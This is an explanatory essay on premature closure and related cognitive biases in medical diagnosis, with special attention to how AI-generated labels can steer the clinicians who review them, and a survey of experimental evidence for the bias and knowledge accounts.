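# Premature closure in AI-assisted diagnosis and why late human review misses it

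## How a diagnosis is made and where AI and review come in

Premature closure is the error of accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives and collecting the evidence that would distinguish them. Doctors first studied it in their own reasoning, but it now concerns AI too, because software gives the first opinion on some cases in the form of a likely diagnosis, a summary of the record or an urgency category. The first label, summary or ranked list is the early framing of the case, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The usual safeguard is for a clinician to approve or correct the AI's output before anyone acts on it. This is a late review because the clinician has already seen the early framing, and it can miss the premature closure it is meant to catch.

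### From complaint to final diagnosis

A patient brings a complaint, such as breathlessness, to a clinician. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes what follows as a loop. The clinician takes a history, asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family, and then examines the patient. The clinician uses the findings to form a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them, usually ranked by likelihood. Tests and referrals shorten the list, or lengthen it if a result is unexpected. The working diagnosis is the best answer so far, and may be one condition or several. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risks, and whether a single disease is enough to explain the case. When the team believes it has the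 explanation, it gives the patient the final diagnosis.

The diagnostic loop has no fixed end, so someone has to keep judging whether there is enough information. According to the National Academies, the diagnosis need not be certain before treatment begins, as long as the remaining doubt is small enough for a good decision. The patient's response to treatment then becomes further evidence. Experienced doctors often stop very early. They work mostly by pattern recognition, according to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, an article of January 2026, matching a few salient cues to remembered cases almost instantly. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, defend many such shortcuts. In their example, a doctor sends a patient with a suspected heart attack straight to the coronary unit because the heart tracing shows one highly reliable abnormality. This is not considered premature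 closure. Closure is premature when a reasonable alternative is still open and a further question or test could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

In a hospital, one doctor also passes the patient and the diagnosis to the next at each handover, often with a sentence or two in place of hours of reasoning.

Suppose a woman with known heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. An AI intake tool questions her, reads her record and labels the case "heart failure exacerbation", a flare-up of her existing illness. She actually has a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The mistake is easy to make because both conditions cause breathlessness and low oxygen, and her known heart failure already seems to explain them. But the usual drugs for a flare-up remove excess fluid and do nothing for a clot, and the clot won't be found unless someone orders the right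 scan.

*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a real, fatal case that began in much the same way, without AI. The emergency resident ordered a fluid-removing drug and told the night doctor that the patient was coming in with a heart failure exacerbation. The night doctor had six other admissions and could not reach the emergency resident, whose shift had ended. The night doctor then passed on a problem list that named heart failure and no alternatives. On the third day two junior residents suggested a lung disease instead, and the senior physician dismissed the idea. A heart scan ordered on the first day had sat unread in a cardiologist's queue, and it turned out to be normal. The team eventually found a large pulmonary embolism and then tuberculosis, and the patient died two weeks later. Mull and colleagues cite a misdiagnosis rate of 55% for pulmonary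 embolism, so her doctors were not unusual in missing it.

### Four errors that are easy to confuse

Some invented figures help to separate the terms. Suppose the emergency doctor, on what he knows so far, thinks heart failure eight times as likely as a clot. He then finds that one of the woman's calves is swollen, and suppose this is four times as common in patients with a clot as in patients with a heart failure flare-up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds accordingly:

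8:1 × 1:4 = 8:4 = 2:1

If those are the only two candidates, the chance of a clot has risen from one in nine to one in three, and he should order the scan.

With premature closure, he never looks at the calf. His 8:1 is a fair reading of the evidence he has, but he is wrong to stop there. Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* reprints the emergency physician Pat Croskerry's definition of premature closure as accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it.

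Anchoring means giving too much weight to a first impression and adjusting too little for later evidence. The doctor examines the calf and records the swelling, but he shifts his odds only from 8:1 to 6:1. He can remain anchored even if he keeps ordering tests.

Diagnostic momentum develops as people pass a diagnosis on. The doctor thinks the odds favour heart failure 8:1 but writes only "heart failure", and the ward team reads it as settled. Croskerry describes a label getting "stickier and stickier" as it passes between patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians, until a possibility has become definite and nobody considers anything else. This can happen even when nobody in the chain reasons badly. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) traces the process through the notes of a 44-year-old man with masses in his brain. His doctors sent him home with a provisional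 diagnosis of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Over the following months, the word "provisional" disappeared from the chart, and the doctors stopped thinking of the diagnosis that way. Repeated scans showed the masses growing, yet the team kept to the diagnosis, partly because he had felt better on steroids, which also relieve the swelling around brain tumours. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy showed an aggressive brain cancer.

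Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of October 2026, traces the idea to aviation research. Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong instruction, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment from 2017, found both kinds when prescribing software was wrong. In a similar case reported by Mull and colleagues, the record system defaulted to the wrong form of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. A tired resident did not notice, and the pharmacist did not question it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing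 them to stay aware of this tendency.

Researchers measure how much advice influences a person with a ratio called the weight of advice, which is how far the person's estimate moved toward the advice divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. If a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 40%, the tool's output implies 10%, and the doctor settles on 25%, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. A high weight is not a problem when the advice is good. The damaging outcome is a negative consultation, in which a clinician starts with the right answer and changes it to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion.

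These biases are harder to separate in real cases. Mull and colleagues use the problem list in their case, which had no alternatives on it, to illustrate both anchoring and diagnostic momentum. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer, lists anchoring and premature closure as one entry in its table of biases. The distinctions are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Looking again at the same evidence might correct an anchored judgement, but it cannot supply the findings of the calf examination that nobody performed. "Debiasing" is the general name for all such remedies, and covers any training, prompt, checklist or display meant to reduce errors from an early framing.

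### How premature closure came to head the list

Premature closure owes much of its prominence to *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers gathered 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, doctors who specialise in adult medicine, from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. They reviewed the records and interviewed the clinicians where possible. Ninety cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Cognitive factors played a part in 74 cases and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65, so 46 cases had both. Premature closure was the most common cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

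Graber and colleagues' ranking is good evidence of what wrong diagnoses look like afterwards, but much weaker evidence of what caused them. Every case in their collection was a known error, and once a diagnosis has proved wrong, a reviewer can nearly always say that the doctor stopped too soon. The collection also leaves out patients whose doctors stopped just as early and were right, so it cannot show how risky early stopping is. Newman-Toker warns that hindsight and knowledge of the outcome can seriously distort judgements about whether a diagnosis was within reach. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, reports that attempts to show that reviewers agree on which biases a case contains have failed.

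A newer Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), at least starts from ordinary admissions. Two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 patients at five hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). Failure to consider the correct diagnosis contributed in 40 of those cases, and failure to order appropriate tests contributed in 31. The study still relies on records reviewed after the event, but the pattern is close to what Graber and colleagues reported two decades earlier, and missing tests are among the most common contributing factors.

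### Where AI enters, and who sees the label

AI can now enter the loop at several points. Some tools are image classifiers, and others are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce written answers. The late reviewer's task varies a good deal from one tool to the next.

| Point of entry | What the AI supplies | What late review means there |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A history from the patient's answers, sometimes with a likely cause | The clinician reads it before or during the visit |
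| Triage | An urgency category | A nurse confirms or overrides it |
| Image reading | A marked area or a suggested grade | A radiologist reads the image with the suggestion in view |
| Differential | A ranked list of conditions | The treating doctor accepts, reorders or extends it |
| Record summary | A page or so in place of a long file | The doctor reads the page and may or may not open the file |
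| Clinical note | A draft account of the visit | The doctor edits and signs it |

The radiologist is in the best position of these reviewers, because the whole image is still available to read. A doctor checking a summary sees only what the software kept, with no sign of what it left out. It also matters when the clinician sees the AI's output. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees it before forming an opinion. In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician records a judgement first, so at least one opinion on file was not influenced by the AI.

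An AI's early framing of a case does not always determine what doctors write. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reported a trial in January 2026 in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes doctors wrote for these patients from notes written without the chatbot's help, and the two groups did not differ significantly on diagnosis or test ordering. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is less informative about the rare cases in which the chatbot is wrong, because a few errors could enter the notes without making them look different as a group.

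The woman with the clot would be one of those cases. The triage nurse sees "heart failure exacerbation" first and takes it into account when assigning her urgency. The emergency doctor reads it at the top of the screen before he sees her. If he orders a chest X-ray, he may copy the phrase into the request, where the radiologist will read it. The night doctor hears it at handover, the ward team finds it on the problem list, and the senior physician who approves the plan the next morning hears it when a junior presents the history. A summary tool also draws on a record that contains the label, a note-writing tool repeats it, and a second AI asked to check the diagnosis starts from text that already states one. By the next morning the phrase may appear in half a dozen places, and a reader could easily mistake the copies for independent opinions.

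There are three competing explanations for why none of these readers catches the mistake. The first is that early framing distorts the judgement of whoever sees it. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that students who met a misleading finding at the start of a vignette, a written test case, read faster and were more often wrong. The second is that reviewers lack knowledge rather than discipline. On this view, a doctor who knows which findings distinguish a clot from heart failure can resist a wrong label, while Norman sees little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise their biases reduces errors. The third is that the AI is at fault because it commits to an answer when it should ask for more information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) found this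 behaviour in all five models tested.

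## The view that a first diagnosis distorts later judgement

According to the first explanation, the cognitive-bias account, nobody reads a chart neutrally once they have a diagnosis in mind. The emergency doctor who has just read "heart failure exacerbation" knows the signs of a clot, but he now interprets each new finding as a fact about a heart failure patient and puts less effort into the later ones. Croskerry and Graber are among the best-known advocates of this view in medicine.

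Their case depends partly on how far back one traces an error. In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) separate the immediate fault, such as a question nobody asked, from the reason nobody asked it. An audit of the woman's case would record that the doctor failed to examine her calf. Croskerry and colleagues would trace that failure to the doctor having already settled on heart failure and so seeing no reason to look. They also rely on Graber's finding that inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause of error, although a large American review they cite lists it as a cause, especially in atypical cases.

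This account usually draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast, automatic and based on recognising patterns. Type 2 is slow and deliberate, and Croskerry and colleagues consider it less prone to error. A breathless patient with known heart failure brings heart failure to mind without the doctor deciding to take a shortcut. If the doctor never uses Type 2 thinking to check the idea, they stay anchored to it and close the case too soon. Al Essa and colleagues think the theory explains less than this, because later research found errors in both types of thinking.

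The cognitive-bias account doesn't depend on dual-process theory, though. It can start from the simpler idea that people want their judgements to be consistent with one another. The conclusion they begin to draw from the evidence then affects how they read that evidence. In one legal experiment, people read a case that included DNA evidence either for or against the defendant. Their opinion of the other evidence, which was unrelated to the DNA, shifted to match the verdict they reached.

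The proposed sequence begins when a doctor forms a hypothesis within minutes, or even seconds, of meeting the patient. The doctor then gives too much weight to findings that fit it and explains away findings that don't. More questions seem pointless, so the search stops. By then the doctor is confident, because he sees nothing in the chart that contradicts the hypothesis. The evidence that doctors misjudge findings in this way is considerably better than the evidence that they stop searching.

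### One patient, two readings

In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family physicians one simulated patient, a 60-year-old ex-smoker whose chest pain had begun a week earlier while he was lifting a washing machine. He thought he had pulled a muscle. The physicians could ask for more information, and much of it suggested heart disease. The pain came on when he gardened and stopped when he rested, it was getting worse, and his father had had a heart attack at 65. Tenderness between the ribs suggested a muscular cause. Nobody could rule out heart disease on this evidence, so the safe course was to investigate. But 47 physicians (56%) diagnosed only a muscular problem, and 45 of them sent him home with painkillers.

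The physicians who sent him home asked for an average of 16 pieces of information and spent 6.5 minutes on the case, while the others asked for 20 and spent 9 minutes. Only 37% of those who sent him home requested an electrocardiogram, compared with 82% of the others. They were more likely to ask to press on his chest, where tenderness would support a diagnosis of a pulled muscle.

The researchers then reviewed the requested information with 52 of the physicians and asked how they had interpreted each item. The muscle group interpreted the important items correctly 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the heart group. All of them knew that pain that comes on with exertion and eases with rest is typical of the heart, but most of the muscle group decided that gardening was not exertion. One physician took the worsening pain as a sign of a developing heart attack. Another said that torn muscles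 between the ribs can get worse before they get better. Average certainty was 71 out of 100 in the muscle group and 61 in the heart group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nobody changed their diagnosis after reviewing the case.

The interviews took place afterwards, so the physicians may have been defending a decision they had already made. The researchers also did not assign first impressions, so the two groups may have differed from the start. One misreading looks more like ignorance than bias. The man's pain had spread to his right arm, which can happen with a heart attack, but only 7 of the 40 physicians who asked about it interpreted it correctly.

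### Measuring the distortion

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, dealt with both problems by creating the first impression themselves and measuring its effect as the case unfolded. They gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two candidate diagnoses, such as heart failure or chronic lung disease in a breathless patient. Every case opened with a "steer", a few findings that favoured one diagnosis. Neutral findings followed, and after each one the physician rated which diagnosis it supported and which now seemed more likely. A control group of 36 rated the same findings in random order and outside the cases, so that they could not form a favourite. Distortion is the difference between a physician's rating and the control average, counted as positive when it leans towards the diagnosis the physician currently favours.

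Physicians distorted the neutral findings, and the more strongly they believed in the leading diagnosis, the more they distorted them. Average distortion on a 21-point scale was 1.04 points for physicians with over ten years in practice and 1.78 for the less experienced. The last case also included findings that contradicted the steer. The evidence in that case balanced out overall, so the correct answer was that the two diagnoses were equally likely. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that 56% of the physicians who had followed the steer stayed with it, and that those who distorted more were more likely to stay.

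With a single scale, researchers cannot tell whether a physician is talking up the favourite or running down its rival. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, used two scales instead, one for each diagnosis, running from no support to strong support. This gave them two measures:

bolstering = physician's rating for the leading diagnosis − control average for that diagnosis

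denigration = control average for the rival − physician's rating for the rival

Suppose the control group gives a finding 5 points for heart failure and 5 for lung disease. A physician who already favours heart failure gives it 5 and 4. Bolstering is then 0 and denigration is 1.

The actual averages were close to this. In the first experiment, with 96 physicians and 43 controls, estimated bolstering was 0.22 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while denigration was 1.11. In the second, 85 other physicians rated the findings both within the cases and out of context, a month apart, and the pattern was much the same. On these figures, a doctor who leans towards heart failure mainly undervalues the evidence for the alternative, and does not inflate the evidence for heart failure very much.

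The split between bolstering and denigration may depend partly on the rating scales used. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) asked 50 family physicians to think aloud as they rated findings, half using one scale and half using two. Physicians using two scales made dismissive remarks about the rival diagnosis for 26% of the findings, compared with 7% for those using one. Bolstering and denigration were also about equal this time, at 0.71 and 0.63 points, and neither quite reached statistical significance. Total distortion on the single scale was 1.24 points, in line with the 2012 result. There is therefore much better evidence that physicians distort findings than there is for how they do it.

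Later findings can also outweigh a first impression. In the 2014 experiments, after reading the contradictory findings, 54% of physicians favoured the diagnosis opposite to the one they had been steered towards. Since the evidence was balanced, many of them had apparently given too much weight to what they read last.

Distortions of about a point on a rating scale can add up over a case. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, had 148 family physicians read a brief description and choose between a common, harmless diagnosis and a rare, serious one. The physicians then uncovered whatever further findings they wanted and chose again. The odds of finishing with the harmless diagnosis were almost five times as high for those who had started with it, and distortion statistically accounted for the whole link. Of those who settled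 on the harmless diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one. However, the physicians chose their own starting diagnosis, so some other difference between them could explain the link.

Physicians who ended with the harmless diagnosis in that experiment looked at no fewer findings than the others, but they interpreted much the same evidence differently. This differs from the 2009 case, where the muscle group had also asked for less information. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (November 2026) reports that nursing students in realistic simulations ended their assessments too early, and that premature closure was the second most common bias observed. Clinicians evidently do stop early, but they can also misread the evidence after looking at all of it.

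### When the label changes what people see

A first diagnosis can distort how clinicians see a finding, before they weigh it. Geoffrey Norman, now a leading critic of the cognitive-bias account, helped produce some of the early evidence. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) paired difficult X-ray films with invented patient histories that suggested either a normal patient or bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways. The histories changed both the diagnoses that expert and novice radiologists gave and how they rated the features on the film.

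Doubting a suggested diagnosis may not protect much against its influence. LeBlanc (1996), in *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, found that novices with a diagnosis in mind reported more of its features than novices without it, however strongly they believed it. Hannah and Brooks (2006) produced a similar bias in a laboratory task modelled on diagnosis. Asking people how likely an item was to belong to a suggested category was enough to bias them towards that category when they then classified the item, even though the items were clear, the rules were explicit and nobody was in a hurry. A clinician checking an AI's diagnosis starts with nearly the same question, which is how likely the suggested diagnosis is to be correct.

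Doctors who miss a diagnosis in these cases often have the skill to make it. *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt* describes nine trainees who examined patients after receiving the kind of misleading background that had led to real misdiagnoses. They found the key signs in 8 of 35 encounters. When the examiners asked a direct and neutral question instead, the trainees found them in 29. A direct question also tells a trainee where to look, so removing the bias cannot explain all of the improvement.

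### A misleading finding placed early or late

Most of this research infers premature closure from the answer a doctor gives. Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly by timing how long people read. Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 vignettes based on real patients. Four vignettes had no misleading finding, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. In one vignette, a 45-year-old with cirrhosis had had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which could mislead students into diagnosing a recurrence. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and students could spend as long as they liked on each. Two judges scored each diagnosis 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

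The experiment tested two theories of how a misleading finding causes diagnostic errors. The finding might make two diagnoses compete, which would slow students down as they weighed them, or it might lead students to settle early, which would speed them up.

| Position of misleading finding | Mean accuracy | Rate of the error it suggests | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
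| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

Students read about 11% faster when a case began with a misleading finding than when it had none, saving around 11 seconds on a 200-word case. When the finding came at the end, their reading time did not differ significantly from the time without one. Accuracy fell in both conditions, and many of the extra errors were the specific diagnosis that the finding suggested, so students were not just confused by additional detail.

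This is the most direct evidence yet that people put less effort into a case after an early misleading cue, but it doesn't establish that early cues do more harm than late ones. The beginning and end conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the suggested errors. Al Essa and colleagues compared reading times in each condition with those for vignettes without a misleading finding, but report no direct test of early against late. The differences in reading time were also not significant on the laboratory screen, where a student who had already made up their mind might be expected to skim the most.

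The instructions may have enlarged the effect. They told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as fast as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct". The students were also some way from qualifying as doctors, and scored only 0.27 even without a misleading finding. But residents show the same loss of accuracy. In one of the five earlier experiments that *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* draws on, which also presented the misleading finding early, late or not at all, residents diagnosed vignettes significantly less well when the finding was present.

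Fast reading also has more than one possible cause. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have kept considering the case but read only to find support for their first idea. This would be confirmation bias, which would need a different remedy. Making people read every page helps those who skim, but does little for those who read every page looking only for support. Norman argues that the shift towards the suggested diagnosis need not be a bias at all, though his alternative explanation does not predict any difference between early and late.

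### What the view predicts for someone checking an AI

Of these experiments, the one by van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2011) comes closest to late review. They gave 38 internal medicine residents four written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis to accept or reject. Two suggestions were right and two were wrong. The residents scored 1.13 on average for judging the correct suggestions and 0.63 for the wrong ones. The researchers also asked which findings they would mention to a supervisor. Residents listed 39% of the findings that supported the suggestion and 25% of those that supported the alternative, whether or not they had accepted the suggestion. A supervisor who hears such a summary gets a larger share of the evidence for the suggested diagnosis than for the alternative, even from a resident who rejected the suggestion.

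On the cognitive-bias account, an AI's diagnosis affects a reviewer as the steer affected the family physicians. When the AI is wrong, reviewers' errors would cluster on its diagnosis. The senior physician approving the woman's plan would pay less attention to whatever comes after "heart failure exacerbation". If he learned about the swollen calf, he would find a reason to discount it, perhaps that heart failure also makes legs swell. He would feel about as sure as a colleague who caught the clot, so reviewers' confidence would be a poor guide to which cases need another look. If he read the same chart again, his judgement would change very little.

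The risk should be greatest when physicians are fatigued, short of sleep or mentally overloaded, conditions that Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, say make bias more likely. Experience is an uncertain safeguard. More experienced physicians showed less distortion in the 2012 study, but experience made no difference to the diagnosis in the 2009 chest pain case.

None of the labels in these experiments came from an AI, so applying the results to AI-assisted diagnosis is extrapolation. Clinicians might trust a machine's label less than their own first impression, or more if the machine is usually right. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* offers a little reassurance about the second possibility, because a run of correct suggestions in that experiment did not make physicians more likely to accept the next one.

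If a first diagnosis distorts later judgement, one remedy is to change how the reviewer thinks. Croskerry and colleagues argued in 2013 that the critical step is to break away deliberately from Type 1 thinking, so that Type 2 thinking can check the first idea. In 2023, Croskerry and colleagues wrote that a casual or one-off effort is unlikely to work, that clinicians will probably need several methods at once, and that the benefits will fade without lifelong upkeep. They also suggested forcing functions, which are steps a person must complete before going further.

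Al Essa and colleagues consider premature closure a consequence of misleading information, not a bias in its own right: "The biasing information is the culprit". If they are right, it makes more sense to have clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's than to show them the AI's diagnosis first and ask them to resist it.

Reviewers could also be required to rate each finding against the rival diagnosis as well as the leading one. The two-scale experiments of 2014 are a small, indirect test of this. About 34% of physicians in those experiments still favoured the diagnosis they had been steered towards at the end, compared with 49% with a single scale in 2012. But only about 12% correctly concluded that the two diagnoses were equally likely, up from 6%. Most of the others had switched to the rival.

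## The view that reviewers lack knowledge, not discipline

Asking the senior physician to rate each finding against both heart failure and a clot helps only if he knows how the finding bears on each. A doctor who has never learned that one swollen calf suggests a clot can think carefully about it and still rate it wrongly. According to the second explanation, the knowledge account, when reviewers miss a wrong diagnosis, it is usually because they lack the particular facts that separate two similar-looking diseases. On this account, "premature closure" describes how the case ended but doesn't explain why.

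Norman, Henk Schmidt, Sílvia Mamede, Laura Zwaan and Gurpreet Dhaliwal all hold some version of this view. Schmidt, Mamede and Zwaan accept that misleading information biases doctors, and have run many of the experiments that show it. At the end of a paper they co-wrote with Al Essa, they suggest that people succumb to bias because they lack knowledge. Norman goes further and doubts that some of the errors attributed to bias involve bias at all.

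### A label applied after the fact

Reviews of past errors tend to find many biases. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* reports that reviewers identified 25 different biases a total of 168 times in 30 emergency cases, or between five and six per case.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether such labels are reliable. They gave 37 physicians eight accounts of how a doctor had investigated a case, along with a list of biases to look for. Each case had two diagnoses that were about equally likely. Half of the accounts ended with a result implying that the doctor had chosen correctly, and half with a result implying that the doctor had not. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the doctor turned out to be right and 3.45 when the doctor turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the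 same. They also did not agree on which biases were present. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044.

The researchers had not written these cases to show any particular bias, so physicians might agree more often about obvious examples. Still, the result adds to the doubts about rankings such as Graber's.

Dhaliwal (2017), commenting on these results in *Premature closure?*, challenged the assumption that a wrong diagnosis must come from a different, more error-prone kind of thinking than a right one. *Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), a published response that agrees with him, calls this assumption "the hypothesis of special cause". A doctor who settles on heart failure within two minutes may be right nine times and wrong the tenth, having done the same thing each time. McLaughlin, Eva and Norman (2014), in *Reexamining our bias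 against heuristics*, propose that knowledge is the root cause of both right and wrong diagnoses, and that mental shortcuts, or heuristics, only pass on its effects. Dhaliwal (2024) makes a similar point in *‘This time is different’*, writing, "Heuristics turn into biases in the void of expertise."

Graber and colleagues found few errors due to ignorance, which counts against this view. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, put the share at about 3%, but doubt that a reviewer can separate ignorance from poor reasoning afterwards. A doctor may know a disease well but not know that it can look the way it does in this patient. He then never thinks of it, and the audit records premature closure. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* found far more errors due to faulty knowledge or skills, and probably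 drew on more detailed information about the reasoning than Graber's study did. It suggests that Graber's method may have misclassified some gaps in knowledge as premature closure. But students know less than internists, so this comparison cannot settle the matter.

These criticisms apply to reviews of past cases, but not to the experiments by Kostopoulou and her colleagues, which did not require anyone to spot a bias in hindsight.

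### Norman's argument from Bayes' rule

In August 2026, Norman discussed the cirrhosis patient who had once had an operation for prostate cancer. The experimenters knew that the operation was a distraction, but to a student it was one more fact about the patient, and it did make a recurrence of the cancer more likely. Norman argues that a program that only applied Bayes' rule would also raise the probability of the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would accuse it of bias. He reports confirming this by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the case, but gives no figures.

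A shift towards the wrong diagnosis is not yet a wrong answer, however. The patient also had spider naevi, which are small clusters of blood vessels in the skin, and greatly shrunken testicles, and both are signs of chronic liver disease. Suppose cirrhosis and recurrent cancer start out equally likely. Suppose also that the old operation favours cancer by 4 to 1, and that the two signs together favour cirrhosis by 20 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show what a student who knows the signs should conclude about cirrhosis against cancer:

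1:1 × 1:4 × 20:1 = 20:4 = 5:1

The operation has lowered the chance of cirrhosis from 95% to 83%, and cirrhosis is still the best answer. A second student doesn't know what the signs mean and treats them as equally common in both diseases:

1:1 × 1:4 × 1:1 = 1:4

This student diagnoses cancer with 80% confidence. Both students applied the rule correctly and differed only in their knowledge. Norman's argument therefore explains the wrong answers much better when the student also lacks some knowledge, which is plausible for students who did poorly even on vignettes without distractions.

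The argument can also be tested, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. A Bayesian program would reach the same diagnosis whether it read about the operation first or last, so if people do worse when the misleading finding comes early, they aren't simply following Bayes' rule. Norman accepts this and calls the observed difference small. The 0.06 difference in accuracy was not significant, but Al Essa and colleagues had planned their experiment around differences of about 0.15. It could easily have missed a real difference of 0.06, so the accuracy scores neither support nor refute Norman's argument.

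The reading times are harder to explain on this view, because students read significantly faster than normal only when the misleading finding came first. A rational reader might also speed up, since Bayes' rule does not determine when to stop collecting evidence, and someone who is nearly certain has little reason to keep reading closely. The order of the findings then matters after all, because the reader leaves skimmed findings out of the calculation. But this is premature closure, and it is justified only if the reader had good reason to be nearly certain so early.

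Kostopoulou's steering experiments are stronger evidence against Norman's view. In Bayes' rule, the weight of a finding depends on how common it is in each disease, and normally not on which disease already seems more likely. The physicians' ratings of neutral findings, however, did depend on which diagnosis was leading. Legitimate use of context could explain some of this, but it is unlikely to explain why physicians distorted the findings more when they believed more strongly in the leading diagnosis.

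### Whether knowledge protects against bias

If the knowledge account is right, doctors who know the distinguishing findings should resist a misleading cue, and those who don't should follow it even if they think longer. Mamede's group has tested this three times with internal medicine residents.

Two of the experiments used availability bias, the tendency to think a disease more likely because an example comes easily to mind. In the study by Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 62 Dutch residents first judged whether suggested diagnoses fitted several patients. They then diagnosed eight new patients, four of whom looked like cases of a disease the residents had just seen but had a different one. Finally, they had up to two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to a given disease. The researchers divided the residents into two equal groups by their scores on the distinguishing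 findings.

On the four look-alike cases, residents with less knowledge wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 for those with more. The two groups had practiced for a similar number of years, and both took about 79 seconds per case. This suggests that the more knowledgeable residents did not do better by being more careful. But the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so these residents may have differed in some other way.

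Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, solved this problem by teaching the knowledge to randomly chosen residents. Ninety-one residents at eight Brazilian hospitals spent two hours studying a set of diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each vignette, they filled in a table of the findings that supported each possible diagnosis, those that counted against it, and those that were expected but absent, then compared their tables with those of four experts. A week later, they judged a suggested diagnosis of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease in one patient. They then diagnosed new patients who had neither disease, three resembling hepatitis and three resembling inflammatory bowel disease.

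Every resident had trained on one set of diseases and not the other, so the results can be arranged by whether the training covered the set being tested:

| Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Trained on this set | Not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Had just seen the look-alike disease | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not just seen it | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Redelmeier and Ng (2020), in *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, question whether the training cured the bias or only made the diagnoses so easy that the bias no longer mattered. The second row is some evidence against the idea that it only made them easier. Easier diagnoses should also have helped the residents who had not just seen the look-alike, but the trained and untrained residents in that group differed by only 0.05, which could be chance. The untrained column is evidence that the bias exists, because accuracy was much lower when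 the residents had just seen a similar disease. Knowledge and bias evidently both matter, and the training helped mainly when something was misleading the doctor.

Redelmeier and Ng's practical objections are more serious. Even the trained residents got most of the diagnoses wrong, they were tested only a week after training, and training on jaundice probably wouldn't help them diagnose breathlessness. Hospitals would need separate training for each group of similar diseases, and perhaps refresher courses. An emergency doctor who reviews an AI's labels all day sees far more of these groups than anyone could cover in two-hour sessions.

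The third experiment comes closer to reviewing a label, because the misleading information was about the patient being diagnosed. Dhaliwal describes how Mamede and her colleagues asked 68 residents to recall the main features of six diseases, and a week later gave them cases with and without a distracting detail. In one case, the detail was a family history of dementia in a confused patient who had strong evidence of vitamin B12 deficiency. Residents who had recalled more distinguishing features were less likely than the others to choose the diagnosis the detail suggested. Without a distracting detail, the two groups were equally accurate.

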